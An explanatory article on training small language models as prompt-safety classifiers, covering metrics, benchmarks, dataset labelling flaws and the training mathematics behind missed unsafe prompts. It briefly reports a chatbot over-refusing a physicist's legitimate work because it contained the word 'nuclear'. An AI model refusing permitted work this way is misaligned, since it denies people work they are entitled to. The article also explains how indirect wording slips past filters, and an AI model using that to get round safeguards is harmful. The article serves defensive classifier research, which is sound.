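# Fine-tuning small language models to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and why unsafe prompts still get through

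## What a prompt-safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A prompt-safety classifier is a model that labels a user's prompt safe or unsafe before another model answers it. Companies that run chatbots and similar products on large language models use these classifiers as filters. A prompt labeled safe goes on to the main model. If a prompt is labeled unsafe, the operator can refuse the request, return a fixed reply or route it to a more restricted model. Similar classifiers often also screen the main model's responses before users receive them, as The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* describes.

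Many of these filters are language models too. A developer takes an existing model, usually a small one, and trains it further on labeled prompts. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned this way and released to classify the safety of prompts, responses or both.

A miss is an unsafe prompt that the filter passes, and a false alarm is a harmless prompt that it flags. After a miss, the main model has to handle the prompt without the filter's protection. False alarms drive users away. The Decoder reports that a medical physicist said Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was unusable because his work often includes the word "nuclear".

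### From a prompt to a score

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic operations that turns text into numbers and those numbers into predictions about text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The operations multiply and add numbers called weights, or parameters, and a "3B" model has about 3 billion of them. In pretraining, a developer runs the network over a very large body of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the network's predictions of the next token.

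For any input, the pretrained model outputs one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher score means the token is more likely to come next. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

A classifier needs only two of these scores. Shieldstral, a 3B guard model that the French company Mistral AI released in August 2026, takes in a prompt together with a yes/no question, for example whether the content promotes violence. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, the model's technical report, read off the raw scores of the tokens "yes" and "no" and compute

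s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the two raw scores. If z_yes is 2.0 and z_no is 0.5, then s is about 0.82. The threshold is the score at or above which the system flags a prompt. Mistral's setting is 0.5, so this prompt would count as unsafe. With a threshold of 0.9 the same prompt would pass, although nothing in the model had changed.

Pretraining alone does not produce a usable filter. Calvi and colleagues tried Shieldstral's base model on their test questions without any safety training, and it never flagged a violation. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) similarly found that Meta's language model Llama 2 produced malformed text instead of the word "safe" or "unsafe". Both groups fixed this with supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a pretrained model on labelled examples, changing its weights to lower its error on those labels.

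### Why operators want a small model

The filter checks every request, so each one adds to the cost of running it. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard on the smallest of the three Llama 2 sizes (7 billion weights), mainly because it was easier to use and cheaper to run. "Small" here means up to about 8 billion weights, and some filters are much smaller. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports that Llama Prompt Guard 2 needs 1.04 to 1.90 gigabytes of memory and about 9 milliseconds per prompt on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). It lists up to 78 gigabytes for GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict.

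A classifier's delay matters because the main model usually waits for its verdict. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) timed their 0.3B classifier at 26 milliseconds on short inputs, against 426 for Qwen3Guard-8B, a guard model from the Qwen team. Size explains only part of that gap. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard took 421 milliseconds, while ShieldGemma-27B took 85, because it outputs a single token and Qwen3Guard outputs several. Writing out reasoning takes even longer. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 792 milliseconds for the 8B GuardReasoner and 57 for its own 8B model, which does not write out its reasoning.

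Such timings are comparable only within one paper. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail* lists 26 to 36 milliseconds for GuardReasoner, a figure taken from that model's developers. The difference from 792 milliseconds probably reflects how many prompts each group ran at once. Timings also depend on hardware. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) notes that guard models of 1 to 9 billion weights take seconds per check on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for a live chat.

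A small open model also helps protect users' privacy. It can run on the operator's own machine, so the operator doesn't have to send every user's prompt to an outside moderation service. Shieldstral, for example, fits into 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Mistral AI's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*.

### From toxicity tools to guard models

The predecessors of these filters were built to judge online comments. Google's Jigsaw incubator built Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity, to help websites host less toxic discussions. By 2023 Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were also using it to evaluate their language models' output, according to Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023). *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in research. The service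 ends on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Inan and colleagues found such tools a poor fit for chatbots because they did not distinguish a user's request from a model's answer, each enforced one fixed policy, and Perspective API had no category for weapons. Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern that most later systems follow, in which a language model receives a conversation and a list of forbidden categories and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Granite Guardian followed in 2024. In 2025 the Qwen team added a third label, "controversial", to Qwen3Guard because safety policies can differ on what counts as "safe" or "unsafe", according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The 2026 releases include much smaller models, such as YuFeng-XGuard with 0.6 billion parameters and GLiGuard with 0.3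 billion.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 prompts, of which 150 are unsafe. The classifier flags 105 of the unsafe prompts and 17 of the 850 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| Safe prompts | 17 | 833 | 850 |
| Total | 122 | 878 | 1,000 |

All the common measures at a fixed threshold come from these four counts:

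- Recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags: 105 of 150, or 70%. The other 45 are misses.
- The false positive rate is the share of safe prompts that the classifier wrongly flags: 17 of 850, or 2%.
- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really are unsafe: 105 of 122, or 86.1%.
- Accuracy is the share of all prompts with the right label: 105 plus 833 of 1,000, or 93.8%.
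- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 77.2%.

A classifier with 93.8% accuracy on this test still lets through 45 unsafe prompts, almost one in three. Its accuracy is high largely because most of the test prompts are safe. Labeling every prompt safe would score 85% and catch no unsafe prompts. F1 is not inflated in this way because its formula leaves out the 833 safe prompts that were correctly passed. Precision and F1 still depend on the share of unsafe prompts in the test set. With the same recall and false positive rate, both fall as unsafe prompts become rarer, and unsafe prompts are rare in real traffic.

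Papers also differ in which F1 they report. The 77.2% above is the F1 for the unsafe class. The F1 for the safe class is 96.4%, and the average of the two, called macro-averaged F1, is 86.8% for the same classifier with the same 45 misses. Zaratiana and colleagues report macro-averaged F1, while *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor design that also compares guard models, reports F1 for the unsafe class in its multilingual tests. F1 scores from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable.

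Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate either rise or stay the same. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, and a random one about 0.5. The counts above give one point on the curve, 70% recall at a 2% false positive rate. Curves through that point can have areas from 0.686 to 0.994, so a classifier with an AUROC of 0.99 can still miss 30% of unsafe prompts at the threshold in use.

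### What small guard models score today

Shieldstral gives a fair indication of how well safety classifiers perform in 2026. Calvi and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.9% across their text benchmarks, which cover both prompts and responses. The table shows this average first, alongside the rivals' averages listed by The Decoder, followed by results from four of the prompt tests on Mistral's model card.

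| F1, % | Shieldstral (3B) | GPT-OSS-Safeguard (20B) | Qwen3Guard (8B) | Nemotron-3.5-Safety (4B) | Llama Guard 4 (12B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all text tests | 84.9 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 69.1 |
| WildGuardTest | 88.1 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 84.4 | 74.3 |
| ToxicChat | 84.1 | 79.8 | 75.6 | 72.2 | 51.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.4 | 84.0 | 74.7 | 74.7 | 73.9 |
| RTP-LX prompts (multilingual) | 70.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 | 86.1 | 43.9 |

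Mistral AI ran this comparison itself, and its *Introducing Shieldstral* describes the model as both outperforming and matching rivals up to seven times its size. On the text average, Shieldstral matches OpenAI's 20B model rather than outperforming it, and four models lie within 1.6 points of one another. Differences that small can depend on the tester's choices. Mistral counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label once as safe and once as unsafe, then averaged the results to get 74.7% on the OpenAI Moderation set; Zaratiana and colleagues report 68.8% for the same model there. Shieldstral's text average also hides larger gaps, such as on multilingual prompts from RTP-LX, where it trails a 4B rival by almost 16 points.

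None of these F1 scores shows how many unsafe prompts got through. On a single test, a classifier with an F1 of 84.9% could have missed no unsafe prompts and had a precision of about 74%, or it could have had perfect precision and missed about 26% of unsafe prompts. In Mistral's development data, the model fine-tuned on public datasets alone had a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 46.0% on a validation set of finely divided policies, so it missed more than half of the violations. With synthetic examples added to the training data, recall rose to 95.0%, but precision fell to 75.9%, which means about 24% of the model's flags were wrong.

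Other developers report that even smaller models do well. GLiGuard, with 0.3B parameters, averages 87.7% macro F1 on five prompt benchmarks, 1.7 points below the best model in the comparison and far above ShieldGemma-27B's 69.6%. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), the 0.6B model ranks second on average in prompt classification, ahead of several 4B models. Zaratiana and colleagues conclude that data and training matter more than scale, and the benchmark averages support this.

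Average scores can hide the benefit of a larger model. *Exstill* compares a 1.7B guard model with a 4B one and finds that the larger one scores only about one point higher on F1. But the smaller model flagged 20.0% of the harmless prompts in the PHTest benchmark, and the larger one flagged 9.8%. For an operator whose users often write such prompts, halving the false alarms matters much more than the one-point gain suggests.

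### Base tests and out-of-distribution tests

All these measures describe how a classifier performs on a particular set of prompts, and the source of those prompts matters as much as the choice of measure. Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 prompts with responses, then randomly assigned three quarters to fine-tuning and one quarter to evaluation. This evaluation is a base test, which uses held-out prompts from the same dataset as the training data. The classifier was not trained on these prompts, but they share their origin, style and labellers with the ones it was trained on. An out-of-distribution test uses prompts from a source or of a kind that the training data did not contain.

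Llama Guard, Meta's classifier, and OpenAI's moderation tool each did best on prompts labelled under its own policy. Inan and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on prompts from Meta's dataset, 0.847 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and AI systems. OpenAI's tool scored 0.856 on OpenAI's dataset and 0.764 on Meta's.

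Unfamiliar prompts are only one possible cause of such a drop. The datasets also define "unsafe" differently, and this measure, like precision, depends on the share of unsafe prompts, which was 48% in Meta's data. ToxicChat was also hard for every tool in the comparison; Perspective API scored 0.532. A lower score on another dataset therefore does not alone prove that a classifier has failed to recognise unsafe prompts, and a careful test has to apply the same policy to the new prompts.

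Users' prompts don't come from the developer's dataset, so an operator needs to know how the classifier performs on prompts from outside it. The question is why a classifier that passes its base test can still miss many unsafe prompts from other sources, and whether retraining can catch them without causing many new false alarms.

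## Writing the policy, labelling the prompts and splitting the data

Before training, a developer has to write down what counts as unsafe, collect prompts, label them and set some aside for testing. Mistakes at this stage are hard to notice later, because the test prompts come from the same data and usually contain the same mistakes.

The flaws in Aegis 2.0, a public dataset from Nvidia, are unusually well documented. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) built the dataset and describe the process in *Aegis2.0*. For *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) audited the released files before training their own classifiers on them.

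### The written policy

A policy lists the kinds of content that count as unsafe, with rules for doubtful cases. The Aegis 2.0 policy began with 12 core categories, including violence, threats and criminal planning. Annotators who found a harm outside the list could choose "Other" and describe it. Ghosh and colleagues later sorted these descriptions into nine more categories, among them malware, fraud and manipulation. Without that option, annotators would probably have marked some of these prompts safe. A classifier trained on such labels learns to let the whole category of harm through, and its misses count as correct answers on a test set labelled the same way.

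The policy also needs a rule for borderline prompts. Aegis annotators could mark a prompt "Needs Caution" when they lacked the context to decide. Ghosh and colleagues treated this label as safe in all their experiments, though they note that a business product might want less tolerance for dark humour than a gaming assistant. A classifier trained on these labels learns to label borderline prompts as safe. A stricter operator would count those prompts as misses, and more training on the same labels would not correct them.

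### The same prompt under different policies

Alderete and colleagues scored their classifiers on several datasets whose labels mean different things. Two of the datasets contain jailbreaks, prompts built to get around a model's safety training.

| Dataset | Where the prompts come from | What the positive label means | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0, cleaned test set | Conversations between people and language models | Annotators judged the conversation unsafe | 52.8% |
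| ToxicChat | Observed user traffic | The prompt is toxic | 7.3% |
| WildJailbreak, sample | Synthetic | The prompt was generated to be harmful | 50.8% |
| Forum jailbreak collection | Posts on public forums | The post is a jailbreak template | 9.3% |

Some posts labelled as jailbreaks in the forum collection set up a persona for the chatbot but contain no harmful request. The policy in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* would class them as unsafe, because attempts to override a model's instructions are one of its nine categories. A classifier trained to judge only content would pass them, and whether that counts as a miss depends on which labels the tester uses.

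The Qwen team's 8B model labels some prompts "controversial", and its score depends on whether that label counts as unsafe (the strict reading) or safe (the loose one). On the first version of Aegis, its F1 is 91.4% under the strict reading and 76.0% under the loose one. On ToxicChat the order reverses, with 68.9% for strict and 82.8% for loose. Across the seven English prompt benchmarks, either reading averages about 86%, but the team's headline average is 90.0% because it uses the better reading for each benchmark. An operator has to choose one reading for all traffic, so the lower figure is more realistic.

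### Policies supplied at runtime

A classifier can also receive its policy along with each prompt. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper on one such model, calls the rules that apply the "active policy" and points out that they may differ between products, regions and stages of deployment. The Decoder gives the example of content that suits a cybersecurity tool but could be harmful on a mental health platform. A classifier with a fixed policy has to give both operators the same answer.

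Runtime policies also help with conflicting training data. Mistral's paper *Shieldstral* describes converting every dataset into yes/no questions, with an instruction that sets how strict the answer should be. The instruction is strict for jailbreak data, moderate for general safety data and lenient for response-quality data. The same text can appear with a question about violence, answered "yes", and another about kidnapping, answered "no". As a result, two datasets that disagree about a prompt no longer give identical inputs opposite labels.

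Shieldstral's developers tested whether the model could follow new rules by using 52 narrow categories, none of which matched a training category one to one. It scored 91.3% F1, compared with 94.1% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. Language models wrote and checked the test examples, so prompts from real users may be harder to classify.

The operator's questions still have to cover every kind of harm the classifier should flag. It is also unclear how closely models follow the wording of a policy. Ghosh and colleagues trained some classifiers with a full description of each category in the input and others with only the category names, and found that the descriptions did not consistently help. They suspect that the model already learned what the names mean in pretraining. If so, a classifier may apply the usual definition of "harassment" even when the operator's policy defines it differently.

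### Collecting the prompts

Aegis 2.0 combines existing collections, including Anthropic's preference data, forum jailbreaks and prompts written to test chatbots. Most of the prompts are short and in English. Alderete and colleagues found that the training prompts had a median length of 16 tokens, compared with 119 in their WildJailbreak sample and 209 in the forum collection. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors. A classifier trained on this data has few examples of these categories or of long prompts to learn from, so it is more likely to miss unsafe prompts of these kinds.

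Of the 33,416 released rows, 990 have a label, but the prompt is replaced by the word "REDACTED" and a pointer to a corpus that Nvidia does not distribute. If a developer leaves these rows in, the classifier trains on 911 labelled placeholders. Another 36 are in the test set, where they could raise or lower the score by up to 1.8 percentage points although there is no prompt to classify. Alderete and colleagues dropped them, which corrects the score but does not recover the missing prompts.

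Generating prompts with a language model gives the developer much more control. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) generated harmful and harmless prompts for WildGuardMix, both worded directly and rewritten as jailbreaks. The training set has 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are standalone prompts and the rest are prompts with responses. Only 1,888 of the standalone prompts come from logs of real conversations. Even with this control, WildGuardMix represents suicide, self-harm and child sexual abuse poorly, according to Ghosh and colleagues' analysis of its topics.

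Generated prompts also tend to resemble each other. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a guard model from Astroware AI, warns that freely generated prompts are too clean and uniform in style, so classifiers are more accurate on them than on real traffic. Astroware AI instead generates prompts from a policy with 2,940 subcategories, imitates the style of real collections, and adds a harmless counterpart for each harmful subcategory. When the same generator produces the training and test prompts, a classifier can score very well on the test and still miss unsafe requests from people who write differently.

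### Human labels and model labels

Twelve annotators labelled Aegis 2.0, with at least three labels per item, and agreed about 74% of the time. Raw agreement can be misleading because people who guess will also agree sometimes. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement between pairs of labellers and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If half the labels are "unsafe", chance agreement on a yes/no label is 50%, and 74% observed agreement gives a kappa of only 0.48.

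A larger model can label far more prompts than human annotators can, and at lower cost. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 label their synthetic data and compared its labels on 500 items with the majority vote of human annotators. The Qwen team chose each label by combining votes from several of its models. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (Jeon, Medler and colleagues, 2026) used seven automated judges to label question-answer pairs rather than prompts alone.

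| Labels compared | Agreement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators, Aegis 2.0 conversations | about 74% | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Three human annotators per item, harmfulness of WildGuardTest prompts | κ = 0.55 | Rao and colleagues |
| GPT-4 against the human majority, harmfulness of prompts | 92% | Rao and colleagues |
| Vote of several Qwen models against human labels | F1 above 0.9 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
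| Seven automated judges, question-answer pairs | κ = 0.232 | Jeon and colleagues |

Agreement among automated judges is notably low, although these measures are not directly comparable. Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions. StrongReject scores how far an answer complies with a harmful request, while Llama Guard checks for listed categories of harm, and the kappa between them was close to 0.1. Two judges with more similar definitions, SorryBench and AILuminate, reached 0.668. A developer who uses a single judge therefore also adopts its policy, perhaps without meaning to.

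The choice of labeller can matter most for real-world prompts, which are the hardest to replace. Rao and colleagues labelled their 1,888 real-world prompts with OpenAI's Moderation API. Ghosh and colleagues later measured an F1 of only 12.1% for that tool on WildGuardTest prompts, which are synthetic. The tool may have done better on real conversations, but any unsafe prompt it missed could have entered the training set as a harmless example, and a classifier trained on that set would learn the same mistakes.

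### Labels for the wrong text

The annotators of Aegis 2.0 judged whole conversations, and Ghosh and colleagues gave each prompt the label of its conversation. They reasoned that a prompt that draws out a harmful answer should count as unsafe. The answers came from Mistral-7B, an older model that often complied with harmful requests. A prompt can therefore be labelled unsafe because of Mistral-7B's reply, which a prompt classifier never sees.

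The same shortcut failed for responses, because a refusal to an unsafe prompt is harmless but counts as unsafe under the conversation's label. Classifiers trained on these labels had F1 scores of 51.1% and 52.1% on two response benchmarks. After three language models had labelled the responses separately, while the prompts kept their conversation labels, the scores rose to 75.3% and 78.9%.

Jeon and colleagues have the reverse problem in their final test, where the classifiers judge answers but the labels come from the prompts. If a model refuses a harmful request and the classifier correctly calls the refusal safe, the test counts that as a miss.

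### How label noise limits training and testing

In the Aegis 2.0 training data, 165 prompts are labelled both safe and unsafe. A classifier that reads only the prompt can't match both labels. Training pushes its score towards the share of copies marked unsafe, so a prompt marked safe once and unsafe once ends up with a score near 0.5. Scattered errors like these blur the boundary between safe and unsafe, but they partly cancel out over many examples. If labellers regularly mark one kind of unsafe prompt as safe, the errors don't cancel out, and the classifier learns to label that kind of prompt safe.

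Wrong labels also put a ceiling on the test. Suppose a share e of test labels is wrong, and a classifier's true accuracy is a. If its mistakes are unrelated to the labelling errors, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With e at 8%, a perfect classifier scores 92% and one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 87.8%, so a real difference of 5 points is measured as 4.2. If the classifier has learned the labellers' errors, the formula no longer holds and the score can exceed 92%, because the test counts those errors as correct. This is one way a classifier can pass a base test while missing prompts that most people would call unsafe.

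Developers can also be too quick to blame label noise for their model's errors. Astroware AI reviewed HaloGuard's remaining errors and concluded that most apparent misses were mistakes in the benchmarks. That may be true, but the company was judging its own model, so independent labellers would have to confirm it.

Removing disputed examples is the usual remedy. Jeon and colleagues kept only rows that every judge called safe or at least five of the seven called harmful. This shrank the dataset by 45.4% and raised kappa to 0.805. The higher kappa is little evidence of better labels, since they had selected the rows for agreement. Mistral's developers similarly removed rows where a language model disagreed with the dataset's label. Both methods discard difficult prompts along with mislabelled ones, and a classifier that never trains on difficult prompts is more likely to miss them.

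### Class balance and repeated prompts

The share of unsafe examples in the training data affects how readily a classifier flags prompts. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples made its model pass some borderline prompts it had previously flagged. (The team's report later describes this model as the stricter one, which is probably a mistake.) Too many safe examples therefore make a classifier miss unsafe prompts across all categories, while too many unsafe examples cause false alarms.

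Aegis 2.0 biases prompt classifiers towards false alarms because of a second training file, which Nvidia added to teach classifiers about refusals. The 5,000 rows in that file pair refusals with 3,363 unsafe prompts that are already in the main file. Prompt classifiers are trained without the refusals, so the second file only adds repeated unsafe prompts.

| Aegis 2.0 file | Rows | Redacted | Unsafe | Rows used by Alderete and colleagues |
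|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main training file | 25,007 | 911 | 50.8% | 24,095 |
| Refusal training file | 5,000 | 0 | 100% | 5,000 |
| Validation | 1,445 | 43 | 61.2% | For choosing settings |
| Test | 1,964 | 36 | 53.9% | 1,709 |

With both files, 59.1% of the usable training rows are unsafe, compared with 52.8% of the cleaned test set. If the repeated prompts are typical unsafe ones, a classifier that had learned the training mix would give a score of about 0.56 to a prompt that should score 0.50 at the test set's mix. At a threshold of 0.5, it would therefore flag some borderline prompts that it would otherwise pass. This would raise both recall and false alarms on the test set without making the classifier any better at telling the two classes apart. Alderete and colleagues trained on both files as released and suggest that the imbalance may have contributed to their classifiers' false alarms.

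Repeated prompts also influence training more than others, because each copy contributes to the weight updates. The 29,095 usable training rows contain only 23,076 different prompts.

### Keeping the test separate

Leakage occurs when test prompts, or close copies of them, also appear in the training data, so a classifier can rely on memorised answers. In Aegis 2.0, 219 of the 1,964 test rows (11.2%) have a prompt that also appears in the training data, and 34 of these rows are labelled differently there.

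Some repeated prompts have opposite labels in the training and test sets, which reduces the effect of leakage on the score. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of the 1,709 new prompts and has memorised the training label of every repeated one. It gets 185 of the 219 repeated rows right and 34 wrong, so its accuracy on all 1,928 readable test rows is 80.5%. If all the labels had matched, its accuracy would be 82.3%. For a classifier that is right on 90% of new prompts, the repeated rows would lower the score to 89.4%. Leakage doesn't cause misses, but it can hide them by replacing new prompts in the test set with familiar ones. Alderete and colleagues removed all 219 rows.

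Exact matching finds only identical prompts. Jeon and colleagues had up to 16 models answer each question. A random split would have put the same question on both sides of the split with different answers, so they assigned all rows with the same question to one side. Synthetic data needs similar care, since two rewrites of one seed prompt may differ in every sentence and still be nearly the same example.

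An outside dataset can also overlap with the training data. About a third of the forum jailbreak collection appears in the Aegis 2.0 training split, because Ghosh and colleagues drew on the same source. Checking for overlap requires access to the training data, so outsiders can't do it for released guard models whose developers keep that data private.

Finally, a developer needs a validation set, a third group of prompts for comparing training settings. Alderete and colleagues first compared five settings on the test set and estimated that picking the best of five could add 1.03 percentage points by chance. The apparent gains were barely larger, between 1.04 and 1.34 points, so they moved the comparison to the validation set. Even on an untouched test set of 1,709 prompts, the standard error of a single result is about 0.9 points, so a one-point difference between two classifiers may be due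 to chance.

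## How training changes the weights

Once the prompts are labelled and split, the developer trains the model on them. In each training step, the model scores a few labelled prompts, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that those prompts would score closer to their labels. Because the algorithm compares the scores only with the labels, any feature that helps predict the label can gain influence over the score, even if it has nothing to do with what makes a prompt unsafe.

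### From a prompt to an update

Each training prompt has a label, such as "unsafe". A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, and the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. The vectors then pass through the backbone, the stack of pretrained layers. Each layer first mixes information between tokens (attention) and then transforms each token's vector separately (the feed-forward step). Both steps mostly multiply vectors by matrices of weights. The 400-million-weight models that Alderete and colleagues trained as safety classifiers have 28 layers, and their vectors have 1,024 entries.

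After the last layer, the classifier needs one vector for the whole prompt, written h. A decoder processes text from left to right, so only the vector at the last token draws on the entire prompt, and Alderete and colleagues used that one. In an encoder every token's vector draws on the entire prompt, so they averaged the vectors. A classification head, a small new layer, then turns h into a score:

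z = w·h + b

p = sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each entry of h, and w·h is the sum of each weight times its entry. The bias b shifts every prompt's score by the same amount before the sigmoid. A z of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and larger values bring the score closer to 1. (Alderete and colleagues add one more layer to the head, but the principle is the same.) A score based on the tokens "yes" and "no" also has this form, with z = z_yes − z_no.

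The training algorithm needs a measure of how wrong the score is. Let y be 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a safe one. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss:

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

An unsafe prompt has a loss of 0.04 if it scores 0.96, 0.69 if it scores 0.5, and 1.17 if it scores 0.31.

The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. For an unsafe prompt the loss is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to z is p − 1. For a safe prompt the derivative is p. Both are equal to p − y, the gap between score and label. Since z = w·h + b, the gradient for the head is

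∂L/∂w = (p − y)h

∂L/∂b = p − y

The algorithm subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. For an unsafe prompt, p − y is negative, so the subtraction adds a small multiple of h to w. The prompt will score higher next time, and so will other prompts with similar vectors.

Backpropagation extends this calculation to the backbone. It starts with the gradient with respect to h, which is (p − y)w, and works backwards one layer at a time. Suppose a matrix W turns an input x into the output Wx, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. Then the gradient for W is gxᵀ, a matrix containing the product of each entry of g with each entry of x. The gradient passed to the layer below is Wᵀg. A single label therefore produces a gradient for every weight in the backbone. New heads usually start with small random weights because if w were zero, (p − y)w would also be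 zero and the first step would leave the backbone unchanged.

### Learning rate, batches and epochs

The multiple of the gradient that the algorithm subtracts is the learning rate, η:

new weight = old weight − η × gradient

The gradient from a single prompt is a noisy estimate of the direction that would improve the model overall, so the algorithm averages the gradients of several prompts, called a batch, before each update. Alderete and colleagues used batches of 16, so their 1,818 steps covered 29,088 of the 29,095 training prompts once. One pass through the training data is called an epoch.

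Most developers use a refined version of this rule, such as Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by that gradient's typical size, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. The learning rate then roughly sets how far each weight moves per step. The classifier is still poor when training ends if the rate is too low, and the weights overshoot if it is too high. Alderete and colleagues tried six rates for LoRA, a method that trains only a small correction to the weights. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of safe prompts passed, stayed between 86.3% and 86.9% for rates from 0.000025 to 0.0001, then fell to 83.6% at 0.0002 and 68.0% at 0.001.

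Rounding can also erase small updates. A common 16-bit number format, bf16, keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight's size is lost. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports that 77% to 98% of the weights never changed in a first round of experiments that stored them in bf16. Storing the weights in 32 bits fixed the problem. Altaf recommends counting the unchanged weights after training, which takes little effort.

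### Why confident examples stop moving the weights

The error, p − y, is a factor in every gradient, in the head and throughout the backbone. An unsafe prompt with a score of 0.5 has an error of −0.5. At a score of 0.99, its error is −0.01 and its influence on the weights is about fifty times smaller. Most of the change in later training therefore comes from prompts that the model still misclassifies or scores near 0.5.

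Adam weakens this effect somewhat. It divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so the steps do not shrink in proportion when all the errors get smaller. Within a batch, though, a prompt with a large error still contributes more to the update than prompts with small errors.

Prompts with larger errors change the weights more, which usefully focuses training on the model's mistakes. But the error doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the score. If an unsafe prompt scores 0.99 because of its blunt wording alone, it does almost nothing more to teach the model to detect harmful intent. An unsafe prompt mislabelled as safe has an error of 0.99 at that score, as much as 99 correctly labelled unsafe prompts with the same score combined. It keeps changing the weights until the model lowers its score, and the scores of similar unsafe prompts fall somewhat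 too.

### A two-feature example

A very small classifier shows how training can produce misses even when every label is correct. It has no backbone, and each prompt has just two features. Feature 1 is how bluntly the prompt is worded, and feature 2 is how harmful its intent is. The training data consists of one unsafe prompt with features (2, 1) and one safe prompt with features (0, 0). All weights start at 0, so both prompts score 0.5, and their errors are −0.5 and 0.5. The average gradients are

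for w: ½ × [−0.5 × (2, 1) + 0.5 × (0, 0)] = (−0.5, −0.25)

for b: ½ × [−0.5 + 0.5] = 0

One step of size 1 gives w = (0.5, 0.25) and b = 0. Blunt wording now has twice the weight of harmful intent because its value in the unsafe prompt is twice as large. The safe prompt's features are both zero, so it changes only b. Every later step therefore also moves w in the direction (2, 1), and the ratio stays at 2 to 1 however long training lasts.

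The table shows the same training with very small steps. The last column tracks an unsafe prompt with indirect wording, (0, 1), which is not in the training data.

| w | b | Blunt unsafe prompt (2, 1) | Safe prompt (0, 0) | Indirect unsafe prompt (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.5, 0.25) | −0.11 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| (1, 0.5) | −0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
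| (2, 1) | −1.79 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| (4, 2) | −4.37 | 0.996 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

Early in training, the indirect prompt's score rises a little because the weight on harmful intent has increased. By the time w reaches (2, 1), b is about −1.8 and the indirect prompt scores only 0.31, so the filter would let it through at a threshold of 0.5. Further training on the same two prompts lowers the score to 0.09.

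The bias, b, causes the drop. The safe prompt's score depends on b alone, so training has to lower b to bring that score towards 0. For the blunt prompt, the large weight for wording offsets the lower b. Late in training, b falls by about 2.5 each time the weight for intent rises by 1, so the indirect prompt's z falls by about 1.5. The boundary between safe and unsafe approaches the line 2 × wording + intent = 2.5, halfway between the two training prompts. For the indirect prompt, 2 × wording + intent is only 1, so it ends up permanently on the safe side.

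A base test made up of prompts like the two in training would show none of this. Accuracy on it would be perfect, and the scores would look better with every step. It would also miss the false alarm on a blunt but harmless prompt, (2, 0), which scores 0.90 when w is (2, 1).

Adding the indirect prompt to the training data with the correct label would change the outcome. At w = (2, 1), its error is −0.69, about 18 times that of the blunt prompt. Its wording feature is zero, so a gradient step on this prompt raises the weight for intent and doesn't change the weight for wording.

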